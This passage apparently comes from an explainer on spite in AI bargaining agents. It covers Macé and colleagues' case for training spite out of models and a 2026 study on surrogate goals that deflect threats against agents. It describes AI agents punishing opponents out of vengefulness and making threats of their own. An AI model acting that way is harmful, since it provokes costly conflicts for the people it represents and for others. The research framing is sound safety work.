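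On the evidence so far, most models' tendencies to refuse or punish are closer to roles than to commitments, since new instructions can change them a great deal. They can still do harm or be useful. A company that fixes the instructions, screens incoming messages and accepts the model's first answer could force its opponents to take these tendencies into account.

### Should developers remove the tendency?

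The first reason to remove spite is the damage that conflict does. Macé and colleagues argue that a spiteful agent minds a fight less, because the other side's losses partly make up for its own, and that it gains more from winning.

Kirchsteiger's formula shows how this can prevent a deal. Suppose two agents are disputing 100 units, and a fight would destroy 40 and leave each with 30 on average. Each agent's satisfaction is its own payoff minus *b* times the other's. An agent prefers a settlement that gives it *y* if

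*y* − *b*(100 − *y*) > 30 − 30*b*
*y* > (30 + 70*b*)/(1 + *b*)

With *b* = 0, each agent needs just over 30, so they can agree on anything between 30 and 70. With *b* = 0.5, each needs more than 43, and the range shrinks from 40 units to about 13. With *b* = 1, no settlement satisfies both. The narrower the range, the more easily a small misjudgment about the other side leads to a fight.

The objection is that a less vengeful model invites exploitation. In the ultimatum example, a model known to be proud gets 50, while one known to be meek gets 20 or less. Macé and colleagues take the objection seriously, especially when an AI that shares human values has to bargain with one that doesn't.

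Macé and colleagues reply that opponents can offer a less spiteful AI worse terms only if they notice the change. Opponents may know little about what shapes an AI's preferences, or may have settled on a strategy before they meet it. Macé and colleagues also expect work on spite to matter most if developers fail to align an AI with human aims, in which case people lose little if others exploit the AI. They conclude that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

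Their point about noticing applies to the benefits too. In the earlier calculation, removing the tendency raises the model's earnings when fewer than 29 percent of proposers know about it. The reply is weaker for commercial models because anyone can test them thousands of times before negotiating. When a model bargains for a customer today, the customer bears the loss if others exploit it, so the argument about misaligned AI doesn't help.

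Developers could avoid much of this dilemma by separating deterrence from vengefulness. A program that rejects every offer under 40 deters greedy proposers as well as a vengeful model does, without any desire to hurt anyone. Macé and colleagues also want AI systems to punish uncooperative behavior sometimes, and they acknowledge that researchers still lack good ways to tell useful punishment from spite. They suggest training changes such as judging agents by their own results instead of their rank, and searching for situations that provoke conflict so that developers can penalize spiteful responses.

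A different approach leaves the tendency in place and makes its consequences less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses out of pride and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

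This works only if the agent gives in to both threats equally often and Alice believes it will. If the agent were less likely to yield to the threat to burn money, she would go back to the advertisements. When the two threats work equally well, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less likely to yield to the harmful threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested several ways of producing this behavior in 101 scenarios. Just explaining the idea in a prompt worked much less well than two other methods. One trained the model to answer the substitute threat as it would answer the ordinary one. The other used three separate prompts, in which the model checked for a substitute threat, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects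 on the model's other behavior.

A model that knows the threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in, so the separation hides this from the step that makes the decision. This keeps the model's response the same, much as a locked prompt protects a role from an opponent. However, the method only covers threats against the agent and does not stop a vengeful agent from making its own threats.
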